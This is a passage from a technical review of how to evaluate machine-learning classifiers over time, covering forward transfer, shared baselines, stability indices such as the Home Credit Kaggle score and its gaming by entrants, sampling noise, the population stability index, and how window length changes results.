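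Wołczyk and colleagues also trained a robot on each of ten tasks after each of the others. The gain depended more on the second task than on the first, and some tasks benefited from almost any previous training. From these pairs they calculated what a learner would gain if it could always start from the most helpful single earlier task. This was 0.46 for the full series, which can serve as a target alongside the baseline.

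Like "backward transfer", the name "forward transfer" can refer to different measures. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, lists two measures under this name: the learning-speed measure for robots and, for other environments, the change in a task's score from one training stage to the next, divided by the highest score on that task.

### Shared and method-specific baselines

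Subtracting the same baseline from every method's score can't change their ranking. Newest-only leads replay by 1.75 points in next-window performance, and by the same margin when scores are measured as gains over an untrained model or a frozen one. The baseline only sets which score counts as zero, which is useful for judging whether the updates are worth the resources they use or for comparing results across datasets.

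If each method has its own baseline, however, the ranking can change. One cause is random initialization, since an untrained network may give nearly the same answer to every input. On a window with 20% spam, a network that labels everything spam scores 20%, and one that labels everything legitimate scores 80%. If two methods start from these networks and reach the same accuracy, their gains over the untrained baseline differ by 60 percentage points. The evaluator can prevent this by using the same starting network for all methods or by averaging the baseline over many untrained networks.

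The ratio that Iovine and colleagues used for Yearbook also has a method-specific baseline. They call it the temporal adaptation score:

temporal adaptation score = mean accuracy on the next n windows / mean accuracy on the same windows after training on each

The ratio is capped at 1. On satellite images of land use, synaptic intelligence, a method that limits changes to important parameters, scored 80.1%, and plain fine-tuning scored 75.9%. Yet fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on future years (27.1% compared with 26.8%). Synaptic intelligence probably got the better ratio because it was less accurate on each current year (30.8% compared with 32.5%), which makes the denominator smaller.

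The result is more extreme in the running example. Dividing each next-window score by the same learner's accuracy just after the following update gives averages of 0.90 for newest-only, 0.93 for replay and 1.00 for frozen. The frozen learner gets a perfect score because its updates change nothing. Dividing by a shared reference model's accuracy of 92 instead gives 0.89 for newest-only, 0.88 for replay and 0.79 for frozen, so newest-only is first again.

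An evaluator can use a method's own baseline to find out why that method's accuracy fell, as with the portraits from around 1970, but needs a shared baseline to choose between methods.

### New classes

When each window brings new classes, the gain over an untrained model is usually close to zero, however useful the earlier training was. Suppose a network has learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the next window contains 2s and 3s. The network may have learned to recognize lines and curves that will help with the new digits, but it has seen no examples labeled "2" or "3".

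The exact result depends on the output layer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own output layer in their test with 100 kinds of object. The layer for a future task is still untrained, so the network's accuracy is at chance, like the baseline's, and the difference is about zero. If all classes share one output layer, the network has been trained to choose only classes it has seen, so its accuracy on the new ones is also about zero. This is why *FreeMOCA* reports a forward transfer of 0.0002 or less for every method when new malware families arrive, although the same measure is about 0.9 when the classes stay the same.

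A linear probe avoids the problem by giving the network a few labelled examples of the new classes. In *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) apply the probe to the next window instead of an old one. Before the network's normal update on that window, they train the probe on a copy of the network, using a small number of examples per class, such as five or twenty.

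The resulting score still has no baseline. Smith and colleagues use a similar probe but subtract the score of a probe on an untrained network. On pictures of clothing, every method, including plain fine-tuning, gained between 11.1 and 12.8 points. On handwritten digits, the results ranged from −5.7 to +1.5 because a probe on an untrained network already does so well there. Smith and colleagues conclude that forward transfer depended more on the dataset than on the learning method. A large gain reported on a single dataset may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the method.

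### Pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset. The "untrained" baseline can then be either a network with random parameters or the pretrained network before it has seen any of the stream. The benefit of pretraining counts as forward transfer only if the baseline is the random network.

The benefit of pretraining can be much larger than the differences between methods. On the ten-class version of CLEAR, Chen and colleagues compared networks that started from random parameters with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With plain fine-tuning, the randomly initialized networks reached a learning accuracy of 70% and the pretrained networks reached 94%. Across the five methods they tested from both starting points, learning accuracy varied by about 4 points with random parameters and by less than 1 point with pretraining.

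Suppose a pretrained spam filter scores 75 on each window of the running example before any training on the stream. Against this baseline, newest-only's gain is 7.25 points instead of 32.25. The frozen learner's gain is −2.5, because training on window 1 hurt its performance on the later windows more than it helped.

Pretraining also complicates the results of Smith and colleagues on photographs with 100 classes, where the methods gained between 34 and 52 points over an untrained network. The methods they compared with their own had early layers pretrained on a similar photograph collection, so part of those methods' gains may come from that collection and not from earlier windows. The pretrained network is the right baseline for an operator who wants to know whether the model has learned anything useful from the stream itself.

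### Differences and ratios

New, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Learning Metrics*, prefer a relative measure of forward transfer. They wrote their report for a program of DARPA, the US defense research agency, whose projects ranged from driving simulators to strategy games and had very different scoring scales. They test the learner on a new task before and after it trains on another task. If the earlier score is b and the later one a, then:

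contrast(a, b) = (a − b) / (a + b)

For a rise from 50 to 80, the contrast is 30/130 = 0.23 and the plain ratio a/b is 1.6. New and colleagues acknowledge that ratios are easier to interpret, but a ratio is undefined when b is zero, which can easily happen with a new task. The contrast is still defined then, but it is not very informative, because it is 1 whether performance rises from zero to 1% or to 90%.

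Ratios and contrasts have another weakness, which is that the ranking can depend on whether the evaluator counts right answers or wrong ones. Take two classifiers with different baselines:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without and with earlier training | 50% → 80% | 10% → 30% |
| Difference | 30 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of accuracies | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Contrast of accuracies | 0.23 | 0.50 |
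| Share of errors removed | 60% | 22% |

B has the better ratio and contrast, but A removed a much larger share of its errors. The difference in points is the same size whether it is computed from accuracy or error. Like the last row, the learning-speed measure of Wołczyk and colleagues divides the gain by the room for improvement. Kappa-temporal does the same, with the Persistent classifier as the baseline.

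When methods are tested on the same stream with the same baseline, the plain difference is the simplest measure and the easiest to explain. The share of errors removed is more useful for comparing streams with different baselines, because a gain of 5 points removes half of the errors when baseline accuracy is 90% but only a tenth when it is 50%. But this share becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect, and Wołczyk and colleagues leave out such tasks.

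### Does forgetting less improve forward transfer?

If windows have something in common, a model that remembers the old ones should have an advantage on the new ones. Yet Wołczyk and colleagues found that many methods reduced forgetting but also reduced forward transfer. They attribute this to the methods limiting how much the network can change, which also hinders learning. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Hadsell and colleagues for a similar view.

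Chen and colleagues object that such results depend on the measure. Accuracy during or just after training reflects both the usefulness of the old features and the restrictions that the method puts on new learning. A probe leaves out the restrictions, because its output layer trains freely on a copy. (They say that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also measure forward transfer after training on the new task, but the original FWT uses the score from before it.)

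They tested five methods on six image benchmarks, starting from random parameters, and calculated the rank correlation between retention and probe accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that runs with less forgetting always had higher probe accuracy. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.92 with 100 classes split into 20 tasks, between 0.65 and 0.73 on the ten-class version of CLEAR, and 0.3 to 0.4 on the benchmark where it was lowest.

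With 20 tasks, average forgetting ranged from 3 points for the best method to 26 for plain fine-tuning, but learning accuracy was between 81.0% and 82.4% for all five methods. An evaluator who looked only at learning accuracy would have found almost no difference between them.

The correlations don't prove that less forgetting caused the better features. The two methods that generally forgot least also trained on all the old data at every update, which could have improved their features directly. Chen and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation in a smaller test, where elastic weight consolidation also combined less forgetting with better probe scores, even though it stores no old data. The correlations also pool five runs of each method, so there are fewer independent comparisons than runs.

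Smith and colleagues provide a partial check with other methods. On their photographs with 100 classes, the rank correlation between retention and the gain in probe accuracy is 0.89 across seven methods, though the two methods with the best probe results also used much larger networks. On the clothing pictures, forgetting ranged from 0 to 79 points while the gains stayed within 1.7 points of each other. There, even a network that had forgotten almost everything by the usual measure still had features that suited the next classes.

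Pretrained networks can also forget what they learned before the stream began. One method in the study by Chen and colleagues trains a new output layer first and then adjusts the whole network. It forgot more of the earlier tasks than the two best methods, but it had better probe scores and kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet. An accuracy matrix for the stream can't show this kind of retention unless the evaluator adds a column for the pretraining data.

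The two sides partly answer different questions. If an operator will keep updating a classifier with the same method, that method's restrictions will continue to affect it, so the relevant measure is accuracy before and after each update. A probe is more relevant to someone who wants to adapt the network freely to a new purpose, and Chen and colleagues recommend it mainly for that case.

They also expect the benefit of remembering to depend on how the tasks are related. If old and new tasks conflict, remembering the old ones could make the new ones harder to learn. They consider such conflicts very rare in practice, but drift can create them. For example, if readers start reporting a newsletter as spam, a filter that still lets it through because of its earlier training will do worse on next week's mail.

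## Stability indices: measuring variation across windows

Next-window performance is an average, so it is the same for a spam filter that sorts 82% of e-mails correctly every week and one that alternates between 92% and 72%. A stability index is a single number that measures how much a model's scores vary or decline across windows. Several are in use, and they differ on basic points, such as whether a steady improvement counts as instability.

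The stability indices here compare whole windows with each other. In continual learning, "stability" often means keeping old knowledge instead, and the "stability gap" is a temporary collapse in performance during one update.

### Six simple indices

Let a_1 to a_n be the scores on n successive windows, and ā their mean. The next-window scores in the running example are 80, 83, 82 and 84 for newest-only, 80, 80, 80 and 82 for replay, and 80, 74, 70 and 66 for frozen. They give these results:

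| Index | Calculation | Newest-only | Replay | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √[Σ(a_k − ā)² / (n−1)] | 1.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation / ā | 2.1% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Range | highest score − lowest score | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Worst window | lowest score | 80 | 80 | 66 |
| Trend slope | slope of the best-fitting straight line, per window | +1.1 | +0.6 | −4.6 |
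| Spread around the trend | √[Σ(distance from that line)² / n] | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The frozen learner has by far the largest standard deviation, mainly because its scores fall steadily. None is more than 0.8 points from a straight line. The frozen learner and replay have exactly the same spread around their trends, so this measure is useful only alongside the slope.

The standard deviation has the opposite fault, because it penalizes improvement. Newest-only has a higher standard deviation than replay, but about 70% of its squared deviation comes from its upward trend. The same thing can happen with real data. *Credit Scores* (2024) follows a machine-learning model of loan default by quarter, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure in credit scoring:

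Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The model's Gini, which is 0 for a random ranking of borrowers and 1 for a perfect one, was about 0.80 from 2006 until the third quarter of 2008 and about 0.84 from then on. Measured by standard deviation, this rise would count as instability.

The coefficient of variation is meant to make streams with different average scores comparable, but it can rank classifiers differently depending on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rate. Suppose one classifier averages 95% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and another averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The coefficients are 1.1% and 2.5% when calculated from accuracy, which makes the first classifier look steadier, but 20% and 10% when calculated from error rate, which makes the second look steadier.

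The range and the worst window depend on extreme scores, so, like peak-to-final forgetting, they tend to look worse on longer streams. If the scores vary only through normally distributed noise, the expected range is about 2.1 standard deviations with four windows and 4.5 with fifty. The worst window is worth reporting anyway because it is easy to understand and an operator may have promised users a minimum level of accuracy. It can't distinguish newest-only from replay here because both had their worst result on window 2, before their training differed.

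The choice of scores also affects which method looks steadier. On the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, newest-only has a standard deviation of 0.8 and replay has 1.5, but on next-window scores replay is steadier. A paper that reports "the standard deviation across windows" should therefore specify which entries it used.

Except for the worst window, these indices don't measure the level of performance, although the coefficient of variation scales by it. A classifier that scores 60% on every window gets a perfect standard deviation of 0. One solution is to report the mean beside the index, and another is to combine the two in one score.

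### The Home Credit score

In 2024 the consumer lender Home Credit held a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had to predict which clients would default, and the organizers wanted models that would stay accurate over time. The scoring code, as reproduced by Coggle数据科学 (2024), in *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, a Chinese article about the dispute that followed, works like this:

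1. Calculate the Gini separately for each week of the test data.
2. Fit a straight line through the weekly values.
3. Combine the mean, the slope and the spread around the line:

score = mean weekly Gini + 88 × min(0, slope) − 0.5 × spread around the trend

The spread is calculated as in the table above, dividing by n. Because of the "min", a falling trend lowers the score, but a rising trend adds nothing beyond its effect on the mean.

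The weight of 88 is large. Over 50 weeks, a slope of −0.0005 per week means a total fall of about 0.025 but a penalty of 0.044. The penalty also depends on the length of the test, since the same total fall would be penalized by about 0.09 over 25 weeks and 0.02 over 100 weeks. The weight makes little sense for a stream with only a few windows. With accuracies written as fractions, the frozen learner in the running example has a slope of −0.046, so its penalty would be about 4 on a mean of 0.725.

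For models without much of a trend, the score mostly reflects the level of performance. Medina and Kong (2024), in *Predicting Loan Default*, give results for several models they built for the contest. Their best, a set of decision trees, had an AUC of 0.778 on their test data and a score of 0.521. A neural network had an AUC of 0.591 and a score of 0.111. These AUCs correspond to Ginis of about 0.56 and 0.18. The two penalty terms therefore took away only about 0.04 and 0.07, and the difference between the models came almost entirely from the level. (These are approximations, because an AUC over all the data is not quite the same as an average over weeks.)

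### Raising the score with worse predictions

A modeler can flatten a falling trend either by improving the later predictions or, more easily, by making the earlier ones worse.

Suppose a model's Gini falls in a straight line from 0.6245 in week 1 to 0.6000 in week 50. The mean is 0.612 and the slope penalty is 0.044, so the score is 0.568. An entrant then scrambles some of the predictions in each of the first 49 weeks, just enough to lower that week's Gini to 0.6000. The mean falls to 0.600, but the penalty disappears, so the score rises by 0.032 to 0.600 even though the predictions are worse in all 49 of those weeks and no better in week 50.

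The gain is possible because an early week affects the slope term much more than the mean. Over 50 weeks, lowering the Gini of week 1 by 0.01 lowers the mean by 0.0002 but reduces the slope penalty by about 0.002. If the spread term is ignored, making predictions worse in any of the first 23 weeks raises the score, as long as the slope stays negative.

Entrants noticed this early in the contest. Coggle数据科学, citing Kaggle's discussion pages, describes how an entrant could deliberately do worse in the first half of the test period and better in the second. Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, an entrant's account, reports that participants did change their models' scores on the test samples to cancel the slope term, and that the organizers were working on a new metric.

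According to Coggle数据科学, the organizers replied that they would change the test data to resemble real use, where a model sees only past results and predictions. They expected this to take two weeks, extended the contest, and warned that they would probably be unable to rescore old entries. They also invited proposals for a new formula. Two months later, at the end of April, Medina and Kong still gave the original formula. Hiding the later weeks makes it harder to work out how much to worsen the predictions for earlier weeks, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

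Several of the proposed replacements have a similar weakness. One subtracts 0.9 standard deviations from the mean. In the example above, this would give 0.606 before the scrambling and 0.600 after it, so flattening the whole series would no longer raise the score. But an entrant could still raise it by worsening the predictions for a week whose Gini was more than about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. Another proposal penalizes each week's fall below the best week so far. An entrant could reduce this penalty by worsening the predictions for the best week. In the code that Coggle数据科学 reproduces, the penalty term has the wrong sign, so a fall would raise the score.

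A score is safe from this kind of manipulation only if improving the result in one window never lowers the score. The plain mean and the worst-window result both meet this condition. So does a proposal that averages the Gini over every run of four weeks and then gives overwhelming weight to the lowest average. The condition matters even when nobody manipulates the score, because a developer who uses the Home Credit score to choose among many models will tend to favor ones that happen to do badly in the early weeks.

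### Noise in the slope term

The slope term is also very noisy. If each week's Gini has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the errors in the two main terms are:

error in the mean = σ / √n

error in 88 × slope = 88 × σ / √[n(n²−1)/12]

With 50 weeks these come to 0.14σ and 0.86σ, so the slope term is about six times as noisy as the mean. With 27 weeks they are 0.19σ and 2.17σ, and the ratio is about eleven. (When the slope is close to zero, the "min" removes part of this noise.)

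Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, encountered this problem with a 27-week test. The study uses a sample of 300,000 cases from the Home Credit contest, with weeks up to 64 for training and weeks 65 to 91 for testing. Its simplest model, whose only inputs are thirteen summaries of each client's debts and late payments, had an AUC of about 0.69, which is a Gini of about 0.39. Its stability score was only around −0.1 because the penalties subtracted roughly 0.5.

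Tan then added three features from a neural network that processes each client's payment history in order. Over four combinations of random starting points, the stability score rose by 0.22 to 0.30, which is large on this scale. However, the 95% interval included zero in all four cases, and in one it ran from −0.18 to +0.57. The gains in AUC were much smaller, from 0.013 to 0.037, but three of the four were clearly above zero. Tan attributes the wide intervals to the slope term and takes the stability gains to indicate only the direction of the effect.

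Even the direction turned out to be wrong for later data. Kaggle still scores late entries on hidden weeks that come after all the training data, so Tan submitted both models:

| | First set of hidden results | Second set of hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen summaries | 0.260 | 0.209 |
| With the three extra features | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| The same, with another random starting point | 0.213 | 0.137 |

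The extra features lowered the score every time, although the size of the loss depended heavily on the random starting point. This may be because the trend changed partway through the 27 test weeks. In the first 13 weeks, the simple model's Gini fell by 0.021 per week, and the extra features roughly halved that decline. In the last 14 weeks, the simple model's Gini rose by 0.005 per week, while the Gini of the model with the extra features stayed about level. The single line through all 27 weeks combined the fall and the recovery into one slope, which was a poor predictor of later results.

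Tan's version of the Home Credit formula uses the highest weekly Gini, but the competition's code uses the mean. Medina and Kong also use the mean, so Tan's version is probably a mistake. The difference would matter to anyone using Tan's formula, because the maximum depends only on the best week, which may have been lucky. The difference doesn't affect the results on the hidden weeks, which came from Kaggle's own scoring system.

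### Sampling noise that looks like instability

Scores vary even when a model's true accuracy never changes, because each test set is a limited sample. If window k has m_k test items and the model's accuracy on it is a_k, written as a fraction, then:

noise variance on window k = a_k × (1 − a_k) / m_k

With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 82%, the variance is 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000, so chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.012, or 1.2 points. The standard deviation would be 0.4 points with 10,000 items and about 6 points with 40 items, as in the malware study by Berruz Chungata and colleagues.

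The evaluator can subtract this noise from what they observed:

corrected variance = observed variance − mean noise variance

The correction has to use variances, because standard deviations don't add up. If each window in the running example has 1,000 test items, the results in squared percentage points are:

| | Observed variance | Expected from chance | Difference | Corrected standard deviation |
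|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-only | 2.92 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.2 |
| Replay | 1.00 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Frozen | 35.67 | 1.97 | 33.70 | 5.8 |

Replay's scores vary less than expected by chance, so the difference is negative and is usually set to zero. This doesn't mean that replay is perfectly stable, because a variance estimated from only four windows is very uncertain.

The same uncertainty applies to newest-only. A learner with constant true accuracy would show at least as much variance as newest-only about one time in nine, so the earlier difference between 1.7 and 1.0 is weak evidence that replay is steadier. The frozen learner's variance is far too large to be explained by chance.

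The other indices also need to be compared with chance. Chance alone would give these learners a spread around the trend of roughly 0.9 to 1.0, so the observed values of 0.82, 0.55 and 0.55 could all be noise. The slopes are more informative. Their standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.7 points per window, so newest-only's slope of +1.1 is about two standard errors from zero, replay's +0.6 is about one, and frozen's −4.6 is more than seven.

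Noise is a bigger problem when one class is rare. About 3% of the clients in the Home Credit data defaulted, so a week with 1,000 clients would contain only about 31 defaults. At an AUC of 0.80, the usual approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives a standard error of about 0.05 for that week's AUC. The Gini's standard error is twice as large, about 0.10. Noise alone could therefore cause weekly swings that look dramatic on a chart, even if the model's underlying performance had not changed.

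The formula for noise variance assumes that the model gets each item right or wrong independently. If 200 of the 1,000 e-mails are copies of one message, the filter will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the real noise is larger than the formula gives. The evaluator can estimate the real noise by resampling whole groups of related messages instead of single ones. Neighboring windows may also depend on each other, which further increases the uncertainty of any index.

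### Monthly variation in a mortgage model

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) estimates how much of the variation on a real monitoring chart is noise, using models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. Early repayment is common when interest rates fall and people refinance. The data cover 1.3 million loans made between 1999 and 2024 and bought by the mortgage company Freddie Mac. One model, called "maintained", is retrained every January on the previous ten years of data, while another has been left unchanged since 2003.

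The noise formula for accuracy doesn't suit these data. The outcome is rare, at about 1.5% of loans per month, and both the loans and the number of early repayments change from month to month. Xu therefore estimates the expected variation by simulation:

1. Keep each month's 20,000 loans, their scores from the model, and the actual number that were repaid early.
2. Choose at random which loans those were, giving loans with higher scores a higher chance. The relation between score and chance is the same in every month.
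3. Calculate the AUC for each month from these simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat this 64 times per month and compare the variance across months with the variance of the real AUCs.

If the relation between scores and outcomes had really stayed the same, the simulated and real variances should be similar. Xu expresses any difference as a share:

excess share = 1 − simulated variance / observed variance

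From 2004 to 2015, the simulation reproduced 78% of the maintained model's monthly AUC variance, with a 95% interval from 57% to 100%. The estimated excess share was therefore 22%, though it could have been zero. On data from 2016 to 2025, which Xu had set aside until the analysis was finalized, the simulation reproduced 70%, with an interval from 48% to 100%. Changes in AUC from one month to the next showed no excess in the earlier period. A monitoring team that investigated every dip would have spent most of its time on variation that a constant relation can explain.

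However, that 78% includes variation from changes in the mix of loans as well as sampling noise, because the simulation keeps the real loans and the real number of early repayments. AUC is lower in a month when most borrowers are very similar, even if the model is as good as ever, because similar borrowers are hard to rank. The result also depends on how strong a relation the simulation assumes. With two stronger relations, it reproduced 83% and 90% of the variance in the earlier period.

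For the model frozen in 2003, the excess share was 40%, with an interval from 0% to 57%. The intervals are too wide to show that the two models differ, although one would expect more real change in a model that nobody updates.

A more sensitive measure finds much more real variation. The calibration slope describes how strongly the outcome depends on the model's score. It is 1 if a difference in score has the effect that the model's probabilities imply, and less than 1 if it has a weaker effect. Xu estimated this slope separately for each month and applied the same simulation to it:

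| Excess share | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained model, 2004–2015 | 22% | 62% |
| Model frozen in 2003, 2004–2015 | 40% | 76% |
| Maintained model, 2016–2025 | 30% | 53% |
| Model frozen in 2015, 2016–2025 | 0% | 84% |

In the last row, the simulated AUCs varied almost three times as much as the real ones, so the subtraction gave a negative number, which Xu sets to zero. But the simulation could not explain most of the variation in the calibration slope, and another of Xu's tests detected a downward change in April 2018. A low excess share for one measure, such as the AUC here, therefore doesn't prove that the model is stable.

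The two measures capture different properties, though. If someone doubles every score on the log-odds scale, the calibration slope halves, but the ranking of the loans and the AUC stay the same. This change may not matter to a bank that uses the model only to rank loans, but it will matter to one that relies on the probabilities, for example to forecast its income.

### The population stability index

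In credit scoring, "stability" often has a different meaning. The population stability index (PSI) compares the people a model scores today with the people in its development data. Its main advantage is that it needs no labels, because a lender may have to wait a year to find out who defaults.

To calculate it, the lender divides the scores into bands. If q_j is the share of people in band j at development and p_j is the share today, then:

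PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j), summed over all bands

Suppose each of five score bands held 20% of the customers at development, and the shares today are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The five terms are 0.069, 0.014, 0, 0.011 and 0.041, so the PSI is 0.135. By the customary rule, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a large one. Some lenders set the upper threshold at 0.2. The formula also works for a single input, such as income.

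The PSI can't measure whether performance is stable, because it doesn't use outcomes. If the right labels change but the inputs don't, a frozen filter's PSI stays close to zero even if its accuracy falls. Conversely, a wave of obvious spam could push the PSI above 0.25 while the filter catches all of it. In Xu's simulation, the PSI is the same in every repetition, because only which loans were repaid changes, not the loans or their scores.

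du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, call the PSI something of an industry standard but criticize both of the usual ways to interpret such measures. Rules of thumb like the cut-offs above are hard to justify statistically. Significance tests have the opposite problem, because lenders often have so many customers that the test detects differences too small to matter.

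The number of customers matters for the cut-offs too. When nothing has changed, the PSI of a sample of m people in k bands averages about (k−1)/m. With ten bands and 100 people, that is 0.09, and the PSI will exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 people, the average is 0.0009, so a value of 0.1 can't plausibly be chance. A fixed cut-off therefore gives many false alarms for a small loan product and hardly any for a large one.

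Du Pisanie and colleagues explain how a lender can use simulation to find a cut-off for its own sample size. The lender draws m imaginary customers at random from the development shares, calculates the index, and repeats this many times. A real value above 95% of the simulated ones is unlikely to be due to chance. To judge whether the change is also large enough to matter, du Pisanie and colleagues propose measures of effect size and overlap. The overlap is usually the sum of the smaller share in each band. In the five-band example it is 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20, or 85%, which is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.135.

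A large value doesn't show what has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry. The index rises and the customers look riskier, although nothing about them has changed. The average predicted risk may also stay the same when one input raises it and another lowers it, so the lender should check each input as well as the final score.

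## How window length and boundaries change the scores

All the measures so far depend on where the evaluator cuts the stream. The frozen learner shows this most clearly, because its model never changes and so gives each item the same answer wherever the cuts fall. Its scores on windows 2 to 5 are 80, 74, 70 and 66. If the evaluator joins these into two windows of double length, with equal numbers of items, the scores become 77 and 68. The mean stays at 72.5, but the range falls from 14 to 9, the worst window improves from 66 to 68, and the slope changes from −4.6 to −9 per window.

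When a learner keeps training across windows, changing the window boundaries also changes its updates. The evaluator then can't calculate the new scores from the old accuracy matrix and has to rerun the whole history.

### What changes with the cut

The network-traffic study by Filat and colleagues cuts 40 weeks of data into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days. Counting only complete windows, and assuming that items arrive evenly, the three cuts differ as follows:

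| | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of windows | 31 | 9 | 6 |
| Earlier windows in the BWT average | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Age of the oldest window at the end | 270 days | 240 days | 220 days |
| Average age in BWT, in days | 140 | 135 | 132 |
| Average age in BWT, in updates | 15.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Average time from an update to a next-window item | 4.5 days | 15 days | 22 days |

The average age in days stays at about half the length of the stream. If accuracy on old data fell steadily with time, BWT would therefore be about the same for all three cuts. BWT can differ a lot if the drop depends on the number of updates or on how much data each update uses.

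Window length affects next-window performance more directly, since the next window can cover the next week or the next month. If a model loses one point of accuracy per week after training, its next-window score will be about 0.6 points below its starting level with 9-day windows and 3.1 points below with 44-day windows.

Long windows also hide drift that happens within them. A week-long wave of spam covers most of a 9-day window but only about a sixth of a 44-day one. Short windows have fewer test items, so their scores are noisier.

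This trade-off makes some results hard to interpret. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) tests whether measures of drift predict the change in a malware classifier's accuracy on the next window. The correlations for one group of measures averaged about 0.2 with two-month windows, while the best average with two-week windows was 0.11. The paper concludes that drift in malware builds up gradually and is easier to see over longer periods. Noise may be another reason, because shorter windows have smaller test sets, making the accuracy changes less reliable and weakening any correlation.

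### The same network traffic cut three ways

*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) shows with artificial data that splitting the same stream into shorter or longer windows changes the measured results. Filat and colleagues test this on real data from 100 busy addresses on a Czech internet provider's network. A neural network uses the previous two days of data to predict the average duration of each address's connections in the next ten minutes. The score is the forecast error, so lower is better, but a positive BWT still means that later training helped with earlier windows.

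The data, the network and the training settings were the same for all three cuts. These are the results, with errors multiplied by 1,000:

| | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | BWT, 9 days | BWT, 30 days | BWT, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | +1.67 | +0.45 | −1.95 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | +0.89 | +0.21 | +0.62 |
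| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | +0.60 | +0.11 | +0.75 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | +0.36 | +0.10 | −5.65 |

Replay has the best BWT with 9-day and 30-day windows but only the third best with 44-day windows, where elastic weight consolidation rises from third to first. Someone choosing a method to prevent forgetting would therefore pick replay based on the 9-day results alone, but not based on the 44-day results alone.

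The ranking by average error also changes with window length. Elastic weight consolidation is last with 9-day windows and first with 44-day windows, where it leads Learning without Forgetting by only 0.09. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs, so differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Errors are much larger with 44-day windows, mostly for reasons other than forgetting. If the reported errors are those of the final model, the identity that links final accuracy, learning accuracy and BWT gives the average error just after training on each window. This was about 11 for all four methods with 30-day windows, and between 26 and 29 with 44-day windows. For plain fine-tuning, the final error rose by 20 points, about 15 of which were already present just after training.

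Part of the rise from 11 to 31 may come from how the data are scaled. Filat and colleagues divide the quantity to be predicted by the highest value in the same window's training data. An extreme value in the training data therefore shrinks all the errors for that window, while one in the test data can produce a huge error. With only six windows, a single odd one can change the average a lot. Methods can still be compared fairly within one cut because they share the same scaling, but the rise doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the longer windows are.

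### More data per update, or fewer updates

Long windows give the model more data at each update, which can increase forgetting. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) trained a small network on six handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, using one pass through each task and no replay. Backward transfer (BWT) was +3.0 points with 1,500 items per task, −7.3 with 2,500 and −15.6 with 5,000. They attribute this to the extra training steps on each new task, which can take the network further from what suited the old ones.

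However, they kept the number of tasks at six, so the total amount of data grew. When an evaluator re-cuts a stream, the total stays the same, so longer windows also mean fewer updates. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, tested this case with 50,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object, divided at random into equal chunks so that there was no drift. Accuracy was about 73% when the network trained on everything at once and about 45% when it trained on chunks of 1,000 photographs one after another. The network learned each chunk perfectly and then quickly forgot much of what was specific to it.

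They also estimated how much of the usual loss in continual learning comes from just dividing the data into chunks. A strong replay method reached 74% when it had all the photographs at once, 63% when they came in ten random chunks, and 53% when each of the ten chunks brought new classes. Dividing the data therefore accounted for 11 of the 21 points lost, or about half.

BWT on held-out data would not reveal this damage. In a stream without drift, all the test sets are alike, and accuracy on them rose as the network saw more chunks, so BWT would be positive even though the network kept forgetting its training items. Something similar may explain why even plain fine-tuning has a positive BWT on the network traffic with 9-day windows. After one short window, the model still has a lot to learn that applies to every window.

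The effects of window length sometimes seem to cancel out. *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) trained a language model to tell vulnerable code from repaired code, using flaws disclosed from 2018 to 2024, and tried windows of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 months. The average next-window F1 over the two classes stayed between 0.651 and 0.667 and was highest with three-month windows. Short windows contained few examples, while long ones mixed different kinds of flaws.

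The range of 0.016 is as large as the improvement that Dou and colleagues report for their replay method over a model trained on the latest window alone. The score also measures something different under each of the five cuts. It averages up to 83 predictions for the following month with monthly windows, but six predictions for the following year with yearly windows.

### Sensitivity to small shifts of the boundaries

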